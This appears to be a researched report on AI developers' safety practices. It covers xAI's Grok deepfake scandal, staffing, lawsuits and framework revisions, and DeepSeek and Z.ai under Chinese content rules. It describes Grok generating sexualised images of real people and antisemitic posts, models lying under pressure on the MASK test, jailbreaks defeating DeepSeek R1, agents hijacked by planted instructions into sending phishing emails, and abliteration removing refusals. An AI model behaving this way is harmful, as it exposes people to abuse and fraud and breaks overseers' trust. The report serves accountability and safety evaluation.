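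The European case concerns how X prepared for the risks of Grok's functions. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before adding those functions. When the case opened, the Commission considered the January restrictions insufficient, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026). A fine could reach 6 per cent of turnover.

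Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls on it as "managed". She argues that Grok belonged in the reports because of the corporate and technical links between the products. If she is right, X should have assessed Grok, and its safety staff would have had to find the right people at xAI and ask how the image tools worked.

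X has been fined only once so far under the Digital Services Act, €120 million in December 2025, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. That case concerned paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission accepted X's remedies in the same case in July 2026, but that decision does not resolve any questions about Grok.

On 23 November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, which SpaceX has bought and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and other Musk companies under consumer protection law. According to the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users and misled the public about the January restrictions. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Both complaints draw heavily on press investigations,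 so they add less independent evidence than their length might suggest, although a trial could force the companies to produce internal records.

The AI company replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and informs the police where appropriate. Whether ten days counts as prompt depends on when the company should have known about the danger. According to the Washington Post's sources, X's safety teams had warned of it before the launch.

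European lawmakers have aimed a rule more directly at the developer. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned systems meant to create child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that a company markets without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This second part could apply to a general image editor such as Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. In June, however, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet settled how national authorities and its own AI Office would divide enforcement (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

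## xAI's safety staff, testing and published framework

xAI was more than three years old when it advertised for a safety engineer for its image tools in June 2026. It had published a safety framework and revised it at least once. Over the previous year, its written rules had become more detailed, but it had lost several of the senior people who would have applied them.

### Four safety staff in mid-2025

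xAI itself gave the clearest headcount in its response to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, which asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on AI safety. xAI listed three people who did longer-term research and built safeguards such as classifiers, and one who worked on immediate product safety. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues at the Washington Post that the AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. That is close to xAI's own count, so the number is probably about right.

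The count of four people doesn't include X's safety teams or the hundreds of tutors who labelled Grok's answers. Even so, those four could not have kept one responder on duty around the clock.

xAI claimed two of the survey's five elements of emergency response: a tested rollback and a tested ability to tighten safeguards. It did not claim a live drill, a line to government agencies or a written emergency plan. However, on 15 May 2025, while the institute was collecting evidence, xAI promised a round-the-clock team to handle Grok's bad answers. That promise could be consistent with the survey answers, because the survey counted a duty roster as part of the emergency plan, and xAI may have had people on duty without a plan.

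In other answers, xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of Grok 3 before releasing it. It reported having no formal risk management for models that its own staff used, although it kept logs of that use for at least 30 days. It also said it had no written policy of notifying the authorities if a model proved too dangerous to release.

xAI answered again for the December 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 8 November. That edition gives no safety headcount for xAI. The company now described its framework as substantially implemented, where it had previously called the work "in progress". Asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) safe and controllable, xAI had answered in the summer that it was working on one. Its new answer was simply "No". That may mean the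 work had stopped, or only that a different employee filled in the form.

### The departures of December and February

The three senior employees who announced their departures in early December 2025 had overseen product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. They left a few weeks before xAI added image editing to X. Co-founder Tony Wu announced his departure on 9 February 2026, and Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his the next day. Fortune (2026) counted at least six other researchers who had left in the preceding weeks.

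One former employee then told The Verge that many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and weak safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee says that staff decided much of what to release in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

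Musk said xAI had reorganised to "improve speed of execution" and had parted with some people as a result. He responded to the complaint about safety staff by saying that safety was everyone's job.

"Zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI had filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The speakers were also anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. But the organisation chart Musk posted after the restructuring, which anyone could check, showed no safety team. Anthropic had made a similar argument when outsiders counted its safety staff by job title. Shared responsibility works best when someone also has the job of objecting to a release and the authority to delay it. An employee can object in a group chat with the owner, but that takes some courage, and no one is obliged to answer.

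### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He alleges that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Kim had worked on Grok's post-training, the stage that shapes how the finished model behaves. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* summarises the complaint. Kim says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that Grok would spread harmful content and contribute to discrimination, and that Grok could even provide information on weapons of mass destruction. He also says that Ba once told him "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim had planned to present his findings in the week of 15 September 2025, but he alleges that Ba instead called him in and told him that they should part ways.

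The complaint blames Ba much more than Musk. According to Kim, Musk had told the company to follow the law and test its models properly. That fits poorly with The Verge's account, in which Musk himself pushed for fewer restrictions. Both accounts could be true if Musk wanted both legal compliance and an uninhibited chatbot. Kim could also have tactical reasons for focusing on a manager who has since left.

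Kim is seeking compensatory and punitive damages, and a ruling that the companies broke California's labour laws. Mullick (2026) reports in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that neither company had responded publicly by 11 June. In October 2026 Kim repeated his main claims to the New York City Council. He said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, and that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. A SpaceX representative, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, told the hearing that she did not know about his dismissal. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told journalists she did not believe Castillo Madrid.

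These are still allegations by someone with money at stake, and repeating them at a hearing does not corroborate them. Some could be checked, because xAI should have records of the planned presentation, Kim's earlier warnings and the reason for his dismissal, and the lawsuit could bring these out.

xAI's survey answers give some idea of what protection Kim could expect. In the summer of 2025, while he still worked there, xAI told the institute that its unpublished whistleblowing policy covered pressure to compromise safety standards and prohibited retaliatory dismissal. But management had to approve any investigation, which is an obvious weakness when the complaint is about a manager. By the December edition, after Kim had left, xAI said that investigators could act without approval. It also said that the policy covered only violations of law and did not name any forms of prohibited retaliation.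 Perhaps xAI rewrote the policy, or perhaps someone else read the same text differently.

### Grok 4 and the missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI had joined other developers in promising to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI did not tell Nolan whether a card existed.

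Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advised xAI, denied that the company had skipped testing. He said it had run evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, also criticised the release.

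Marks and Barak worked for competitors, and Hendrycks was defending a company he advised, but nobody disputed that xAI had given outsiders nothing to check. Competitors' records were also mixed. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing the accompanying cards.

xAI did eventually publish a card for Grok 4, so its failure was lateness, as at OpenAI and Google. Publishing late still matters. Customers choose a model without knowing its risks, and outsiders cannot easily tell which tests came before the release. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now promises a detailed card for each frontier model.

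The table combines xAI's own approximate training dates with what is known about testing.

| Model | Training began | Released | Testing or documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | September 2024 | February 2025 | no outside tests before release, by xAI's own answer |
| Grok 4 | September 2024 | July 2025 | outside tests by organisations xAI did not name; card published late |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | September 2024 | August 2025 | alleged breach of xAI's own framework |
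| Grok 4.1 | May 2025 | November 2025 | probably among the "current models" whose hacking ability outsiders had assessed by 30 December |

xAI released Grok 4 about 20 weeks after Grok 3. Its coding model followed seven weeks later, and Grok 4.1 came a little over four months after Grok 4. In this period, xAI went from commissioning no outside tests to commissioning some. But it did not tell the Future of Life Institute which organisations tested Grok 4, so readers of the institute's survey cannot ask the testers about the results. The institute recommended more testing before future releases than Grok 4 had received.

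### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI published its framework in August 2025 and released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, about a week later. That release violated the framework, The Information reported, citing company documents. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, had noticed the violation first. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs it, accused xAI of trying to break its policy quietly.

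The alleged breach probably concerned one of the framework's numerical thresholds, because little else in it seems firm enough to break. The version of 30 December 2025 contains two such thresholds, which xAI (2025) calls its risk acceptance criteria for deployment:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
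- The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt pressures it to lie.

Neither limit is demanding. Suppose a model is right at the limit for restricted questions, answering 1 in 20, and each answer is independent of the others. Someone who asks 20 such questions then has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. In practice, xAI might block the account before the twentieth attempt, or the person might find a wording that works more often. A model that lied under pressure 49 times out of 100 would meet the honesty limit.

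A developer could reasonably argue that the honesty test matters less for a tool that writes code than for a chatbot. The December framework leaves room for that argument by providing that the expected benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. xAI could therefore exceed a threshold and still claim to have followed its rules. A better rule would require the company to publish the reason for each exception and the name of the person who approved it.

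In his lawsuit, Kim alleges that Ba misrepresented the same model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. The allegation makes The Information's report somewhat more believable, since both describe xAI avoiding checks on the same release. But Kim filed his complaint months after the report appeared, and the two concern different rules.

### Three versions of the framework

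xAI's framework was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute assessed it in the summer of 2025. The final version followed that August. xAI revised it on 30 December and again on 30 June 2026.

| | August 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | narrow coverage, according to the Future of Life Institute | malicious use; loss of control | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
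| Thresholds | numerical | under 1 in 20 restricted answers; under 1 in 2 on the honesty test | no numbers; xAI decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| Response to a breach or incident | no stated link from a breached threshold to a remedy | four steps that xAI "may" take | xAI will investigate; it may suspend users or shut the system down |
| Who can stop a release | responsibilities unclear, according to the institute | "risk owners", whom xAI does not name | "risk owners", whom xAI does not name |

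The June version has firmer rules about releases. xAI (2026) now requires its evaluations before any public release and promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and may run smaller evaluations when it updates a model or after a serious incident. If xAI kept to its 2025 pace of a major model every four or five months, some models would come out between full assessments.

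Without numbers, though, an outsider can hardly tell whether xAI has kept these promises. Anyone with access to the test could establish that a model lied in 70 per cent of cases and so broke the December limit, but outsiders cannot establish that xAI wrongly judged a risk acceptable. Human judgement does belong in the decision, since a developer may tune a model to pass one test and make its score misleading. xAI could have kept its limits as a minimum and added judgement on top.

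Under the December framework, xAI may respond to an imminent threat by notifying law enforcement, revoking the accounts involved, temporarily shutting down the system and reviewing the event afterwards, but none of these steps is required. In the June version, xAI commits to investigating critical incidents and to sending the authorities a report whenever the law requires one. Shutting down a system remains optional, and the framework does not specify who makes that decision. xAI also added employees and customers as sources of warnings, which might help with the kind of failure in which X's safety teams could not find anyone at xAI to tell.

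Neither version would have helped much against the sexualised images. xAI dated its December framework one day after it launched the editing feature, and within days strangers were using Grok's public presence on X to humiliate women. The framework deals at length with pathogens and with hypothetical systems that escape human control, but it doesn't cover altering photographs of real people. It does describe Grok's public presence on X as a way to spot risks and respond to them quickly.

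xAI's assessment of hacking changed considerably in six months. In December it cited outside tests in which its models performed below a human professional, and it relied on the models' basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June it accepted that frontier models with the right software tools could already give attackers meaningful help. It now lists training against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), filters and monitoring as safeguards. xAI also dropped its earlier section on public transparency and outside review, although nearly everything in that section had been optional.

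### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 gives these documents legal force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date on xAI's revised framework. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

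All the developers it covers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The revenue threshold affects young companies most. A laboratory that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a very powerful model, and California would not require it to publish a safety framework. xAI is unlikely to be exempt, because SpaceX's revenue counts too. xAI states in its December framework that it complies with the California law.

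SB 53 also focuses on disasters. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes, requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images do not fit this definition, so the law's reporting duty would probably not have covered the failures xAI is best known for.

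A law that makes companies follow their own rules may also encourage them to write vaguer ones. xAI had two numerical thresholds when SB 53 took effect and none six months later. The timing suggests that the law may have contributed to the change. However, the June framework borrows its structure and vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice, and xAI may have dropped the numbers while rewriting it. Lawmakers could remove any incentive to be vague by requiring measurable thresholds.

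### Releasing early or testing first

xAI makes a case for early release in its December framework. Most people use AI in private, so outsiders rarely see a model misbehave. Grok answers in public on X, where thousands of people can spot a fault and complain. On this view, public use is itself a form of testing, and it covers more situations than a small staff could think of.

The argument holds for some faults. Few testers would have thought to ask Grok 4 for its surname, but users did within a week of the release, and the question led it to the "MechaHitler" meme.

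The argument for relying on users to find faults is weak when harm is hidden or irreversible. Someone planning a biological attack, for instance, will not post their chatbot conversation on X. Relying on users also requires people on duty who read complaints and can act on them, which was hard for a company with four safety staff.

The time needed to test a model before release can be estimated roughly. In its December 2025 survey, the institute asked companies for the longest period of continuous access that any outside tester had to their best model before its release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest period any company reported was more than five weeks.

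Three weeks is about 15 per cent of the 20 weeks between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and five weeks is a quarter. But xAI would not have to slow its research by that much. By its own dates, it began training Grok 4.1 about two months before it released Grok 4, so researchers could have continued with the next model while outsiders tested the finished one. xAI would instead lose a few weeks of sales and attention. That may be enough to deter a company in a close race, particularly if its managers would rather release an unsafe model than one that performs poorly, as Ba indicated he would, according to Kim's complaint.

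Those access times do not prove that testing was thorough, however. Google DeepMind's testers reported interim findings before the launch and kept testing afterwards. OpenAI allowed broad internal use of o3, an earlier model, before outside testers had finished. Testers can also miss problems they are not looking for, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o.

More testing of new models would not have prevented the worst text incidents at xAI, which came from later changes to the prompt and surrounding code. But a few days of testing the image tool would probably have confirmed the abuse that X's safety teams had predicted. For a company as small as xAI was, the sensible compromise is to release ordinary improvements quickly and hold back new abilities, such as editing photographs of strangers, until testers have tried to abuse them.

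### From fourth to seventh in the AI Safety Index

xAI came fourth in both 2025 editions of the index and seventh in July 2026.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Overall | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
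| Governance and accountability | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | C | D |
| Answered the survey | yes | yes | no |

xAI's grade for its safety framework did not improve after it wrote a fuller one. The draft received a D+, as did the August 2025 version, and the grade fell to a D in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers' main objection was that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds were not binding. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no tests of whether Grok could speed up AI research.

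About three quarters of the fall in xAI's score between December and July came from governance and information sharing, when letter grades are converted into points. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence of good practice. Its earlier answers were often unflattering, but they showed how many safety staff it had and which controls it had tested.

The change in rank overstates the decline a little. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December, so a small loss could lower a company's rank by several places. Meta's improved score would have pushed xAI down to fifth even if xAI's score had not changed. The panel may also have become stricter with the weaker companies. Its membership had changed, and DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI did. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud lost much less, and xAI had been through a scandal and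 a series of departures.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July grades do not reflect the framework that xAI published at the end of June. The reviewers had asked xAI to tie its thresholds to binding consequences. The June framework allows release only if the level of risk is acceptable, but it no longer contains thresholds that outsiders could use to tell when xAI has exceeded that level.

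## DeepSeek and Z.ai under Chinese content rules

xAI wrote its own safety rules and could rewrite them when it liked. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China have to satisfy the state's rules on content first, so DeepSeek and Z.ai had a legal reason to build content review early. Both also publish their models with open weights, and a filter on a company's own service does nothing about copies of the model elsewhere.

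### What a provider builds before launch

In July 2023, the month of DeepSeek's founding, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services. The measures require providers to assess the safety of services that could influence public opinion and to register those services with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, details the assessment and took effect on 1 November 2025. A technical document with the same title, dated February 2024, gave providers guidance before the standard existed.

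| What the provider needs | Minimum in the 2025 standard | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords covering 17 risks | weekly |
| Questions for testing the model's answers | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500; it refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 | monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500; it refuses at most 5 per cent of a sample of 300 | monthly |
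| Safe answers | at least 90 per cent in a sample of 1,000, checked by people, and in another checked by software | after important updates |
| Clean training data | at least 96 per cent of 4,000 items that people check, for each type of data | – |

Most of these numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the standard is formally only recommended. Companies still have a strong reason to comply because the standard is connected to registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive market.

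A keyword library is the simplest of these tools. Software checks a user's request or a page of training data against the list and flags any match. Users can avoid a keyword by rephrasing, as they did with Grok's image filter, so the standard also provides for classifiers that cover all 31 risks.

A provider can't pass by refusing every sensitive question. The model may refuse no more than one in 20 of the questions it should answer, which include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on those subjects, which is harder than blocking them. The 90 per cent minimum also applies to the model's output before any filtering.

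The test is less strict than it looks. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, although the questions are meant to provoke them. A model that answered safely 89 per cent of the time would still pass by chance about one time in six. The larger weakness is that a provider assessing itself writes its own questions, and the numerical requirements don't prevent it from writing easy ones.

The staffing rules are looser. Providers need enough monitoring staff for the scale of the service, but the standard gives no ratio. These employees follow changes in national policy, analyse complaints and help to improve the model's answers. Providers must also offer a complaint channel, such as a telephone line or an email address, and set their own time limit for handling complaints. They must suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content, under rules they have announced in advance.

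A rough calculation suggests that a small company could build the first version quickly. If one employee writes and checks 50 test questions a day, the 3,000 questions take 60 working days, or 12 days for a team of five. At two minutes per answer, people could review the sampled answers and refusals in about 53 hours. Classifiers, more languages and images would take more time, and the weekly and monthly updates require permanent staff. A newcomer could still plausibly build this kind of content review in a month or two, without hiring from the small pool of alignment researchers.

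The standard covers incident response in less detail. It requires providers to have emergency measures, model backups and a recovery strategy, and to repeat their safety assessment after important updates. But it doesn't set a deadline for rollbacks or require live drills or a round-the-clock roster.

### What the 31 risks include and omit

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information;
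- nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health;
- five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven concern other people's rights, including their health, privacy, reputation and likeness;
- two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

The rules require at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and none for the remaining 14 risks. The system uses the same staff and software for political censorship and user safety.

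The list would have covered xAI's best-known failures. Grok's antisemitic posts fall under ethnic hatred, and its altered photographs under pornography and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness. California's SB 53, which focuses on disasters, would probably not have covered either.

The Chinese list has the opposite weakness. It has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, for deception by the model, or for a system that escapes human control. Regulators could fit some of these risks under terrorism, national security or the general entry for illegal content, but a provider could still meet every quota in the appendix without writing any questions about pathogens.

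### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. A large-scale attack hit the company about a week later, according to Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025). That month, anyone on the internet could also read and control a DeepSeek database that held users' conversations.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the database "within minutes" of starting to look, and it had no password, according to Fortune (2025). It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records* dates the earliest entries to 6 January and lists two addresses for the database, which may be why Trend Micro counts two databases.

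Wiz alerted DeepSeek immediately and reported that DeepSeek "promptly" secured the data. DeepSeek had closed the database by the time Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the closure came at most 23 days after the first log entry. It is unclear exactly how long DeepSeek took to secure the database after the alert, when the database first became accessible, or whether anyone else had copied the data.

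R1's popularity does little to excuse the exposure. The logs begin two weeks before its release, so DeepSeek may well have made the mistake before the rush of new users, whose arrival made it far more serious. An open database is easy to close once someone knows about it. DeepSeek's failure was in detection, as it was for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A routine scan of the company's own internet addresses should have been enough to find the database.

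A provider could pass every test of its model's answers while leaving such a database open. The 2025 standard does require providers to audit their code and to separate training systems from those that serve users, partly to prevent leaks, but it sets no numerical targets for either.

### How DeepSeek's models did in outside tests

On 31 January 2025, two days after Wiz's announcement, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1. It blocked none of the 50 common jailbreak prompts they gave it, Fortune (2025) reported. The answers included misinformation and instructions for cybercrime. Although the sample was small, the result makes it unlikely that R1 would have blocked more than about 6 per cent of such prompts.

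The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran a broader test later that year. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results for R1-0528, the most secure of the three:

- With a common jailbreak, it answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
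- Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

The US government had told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI, and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick used the release to declare that American AI dominates, so CAISI is not neutral. But Cisco and a university had already found the same weakness in an earlier version of R1.

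CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, not through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its figures apply to the downloaded models but may understate the protection in DeepSeek's app, because the keyword lists and classifiers required in China run on the company's servers.

There is less evidence on V4, DeepSeek's main release of 2026. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro's capability and cost and put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, but reported no safeguard tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but failed almost completely under adversarial testing, and that DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known weakness.

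A developer that trained mainly to pass banks of direct questions might well end up with such a model. The Chinese standard calls for providers to watch for attacks on their services, but it doesn't require a minimum share of disguised requests in the question banks. Other explanations, such as a small safety team or a hurried release, fit equally well. The tests measured different things, so they can't show how much DeepSeek improved between R1 and V4.

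DeepSeek has disclosed at least some information about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pre-training. The report found this account incomplete because it did not distinguish pages DeepSeek had collected itself from existing public datasets. DeepSeek also helped draft the 2025 national standard, so it almost certainly knew what careful testing involves. But as of June 2026 it had not published a safety framework, so outsiders could not tell which test results would make it delay a release.

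### Incident response for open weights

A developer that publishes open weights can respond fully to an incident only on the service it runs itself.

| Step | On the developer's own service | For copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | logs, filters and complaints | reports from researchers, hosting companies and victims |
| Contain | restrict the model or roll it back | ask download sites to remove the file |
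| Repair | replace the model for everyone | publish a better version, which users may ignore |
| Inform | contact account holders | publish a warning and alert known hosts |
| Learn | change tests and procedures | change them before the next release |

Removing a file from download sites stops some new users from getting it, but people who already have a copy can keep it and share it. Honest users will probably install a repaired version, but someone who wants the fault will keep the old one and may even learn what to look for from a detailed public warning.

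Better training before release can only partly prevent misuse, because users can edit a model's parameters to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested only misuse through prompts, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

The developer therefore has to do most of the work before it releases the weights. It can test the model with its refusals removed, give hosting companies early access and offer the model only through its own service for a while. After release, its main chance to fix faults is in its next model. If a publicly known fault reappears there, the developer cannot attribute it to old copies that it was unable to change.

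The Chinese standard contains a partial alternative for models that run on a phone or other device. The provider has to activate the service through an official channel, check the model's output on the device and send security updates whenever the device connects to the network. This works because the provider controls the software around the model, but a person who downloads the weights alone can run them without that software. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, so its duties seem to fall on whoever runs a downloaded model for the public, and less clearly on the developer who published it.

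*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent also had reasonably stable arrangements under an indicator that included the governance of open models. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its published weights may therefore have no obvious authority to notify in most of the countries where people use them.

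Open weights can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because commercial models would not process the data. A developer that hosts its model can cut off attackers' access, but it may also refuse requests from defenders.

### Z.ai's claims and the available checks

Z.ai was the only company to claim all five elements of emergency response in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, though its rollback can cover only the models it runs itself. It also described a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff who work on immediate product safety, including classifiers and jailbreak prevention. Ten people would be enough for a round-the-clock roster. Z.ai did not mention a team for longer-term alignment research.

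Z.ai said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if testing showed that a model posed an unacceptable risk. But it had no published safety framework defining unacceptable risk, so outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a notification. Z.ai also said that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, and that it had not published the plan because the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained.

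CAISI provides some independent evidence about the Safety Center's subject, if not about the centre itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI tested it in several ways:

- For openly malicious cyber requests, CAISI used 30 requests and chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests even with the jailbreak.
- None of 31 public attacks succeeded in hijacking an agent built on the model. It also held out longer against attacks tailored to it than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.
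- GLM-5.2 never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved developing software exploits, where the requests did not sound malicious.
- It answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones.

These results are better than DeepSeek's and are what one would expect if Z.ai did have people working on jailbreaks. But the comparison with American models is uneven, because CAISI left the American developers' filters on and added none to the Chinese models, to match how people would run them at home. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own for safeguards or agent security.

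None of this confirms the drill, the roster or the government contacts. As a company listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, Z.ai can face penalties for misleading investors, so a dated account of a drill in its filings would be better evidence than a survey answer. The regulator could also confirm that it has a contact at the company, without revealing anything about the model.

Z.ai has had more time than DeepSeek. CAISI dates the first models in Z.ai's GLM series to March 2021, more than a year before GLM-130B. Z.ai also had money to hire, with revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026. Around ten safety staff is few for a company worth that much, although revenue is a better guide to what it could afford.

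### Whether the rules build only content review

The Future of Life Institute's grades are a rough test of whether Chinese law speeds up content review more than other safety work. The table covers three of the six domains and omits the three leading American developers.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
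| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Meta | D- | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies do as well as or better than these Western ones on current harms, and no better on the other two. This fits the idea that the law makes companies build what it measures. But the comparison is weak because it covers only six companies, and the grade for current harms also includes privacy, watermarking and military use.

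CAISI's tests of another Chinese model support the idea a little. Kimi K2 Thinking, made by Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English it agreed with only 7 per cent. Developers may have concentrated on the language that matters most to their regulator. But Chinese training data probably contains more of those talking points, so the difference could arise without deliberate effort.

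The most likely reason for the imbalance is that content is easier to regulate. An official can count keywords and refusals, and a new company can hire people to write both. There is no comparable test for whether a model will deceive its developer, so a law requiring one would be hard to enforce. The rules could also draw staff away from alignment, because a small team that updates its keywords every week has less time for research. However, DeepSeek might have done no more alignment work without the rules, since Mistral has no such rules at home and received the same two failing grades.

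Chinese companies could fairly reply that foreign graders undervalue compliance they cannot read about in English. Georgetown's translation of the 2025 standard is dated 28 May 2026, six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The index also gives credit for taking part in G7 and European Union processes, but has no separate indicator for registration in China. The standard requires providers to keep records for assessors but does not require them to publish test results, so a company could do a great deal of work that foreign reviewers never see.

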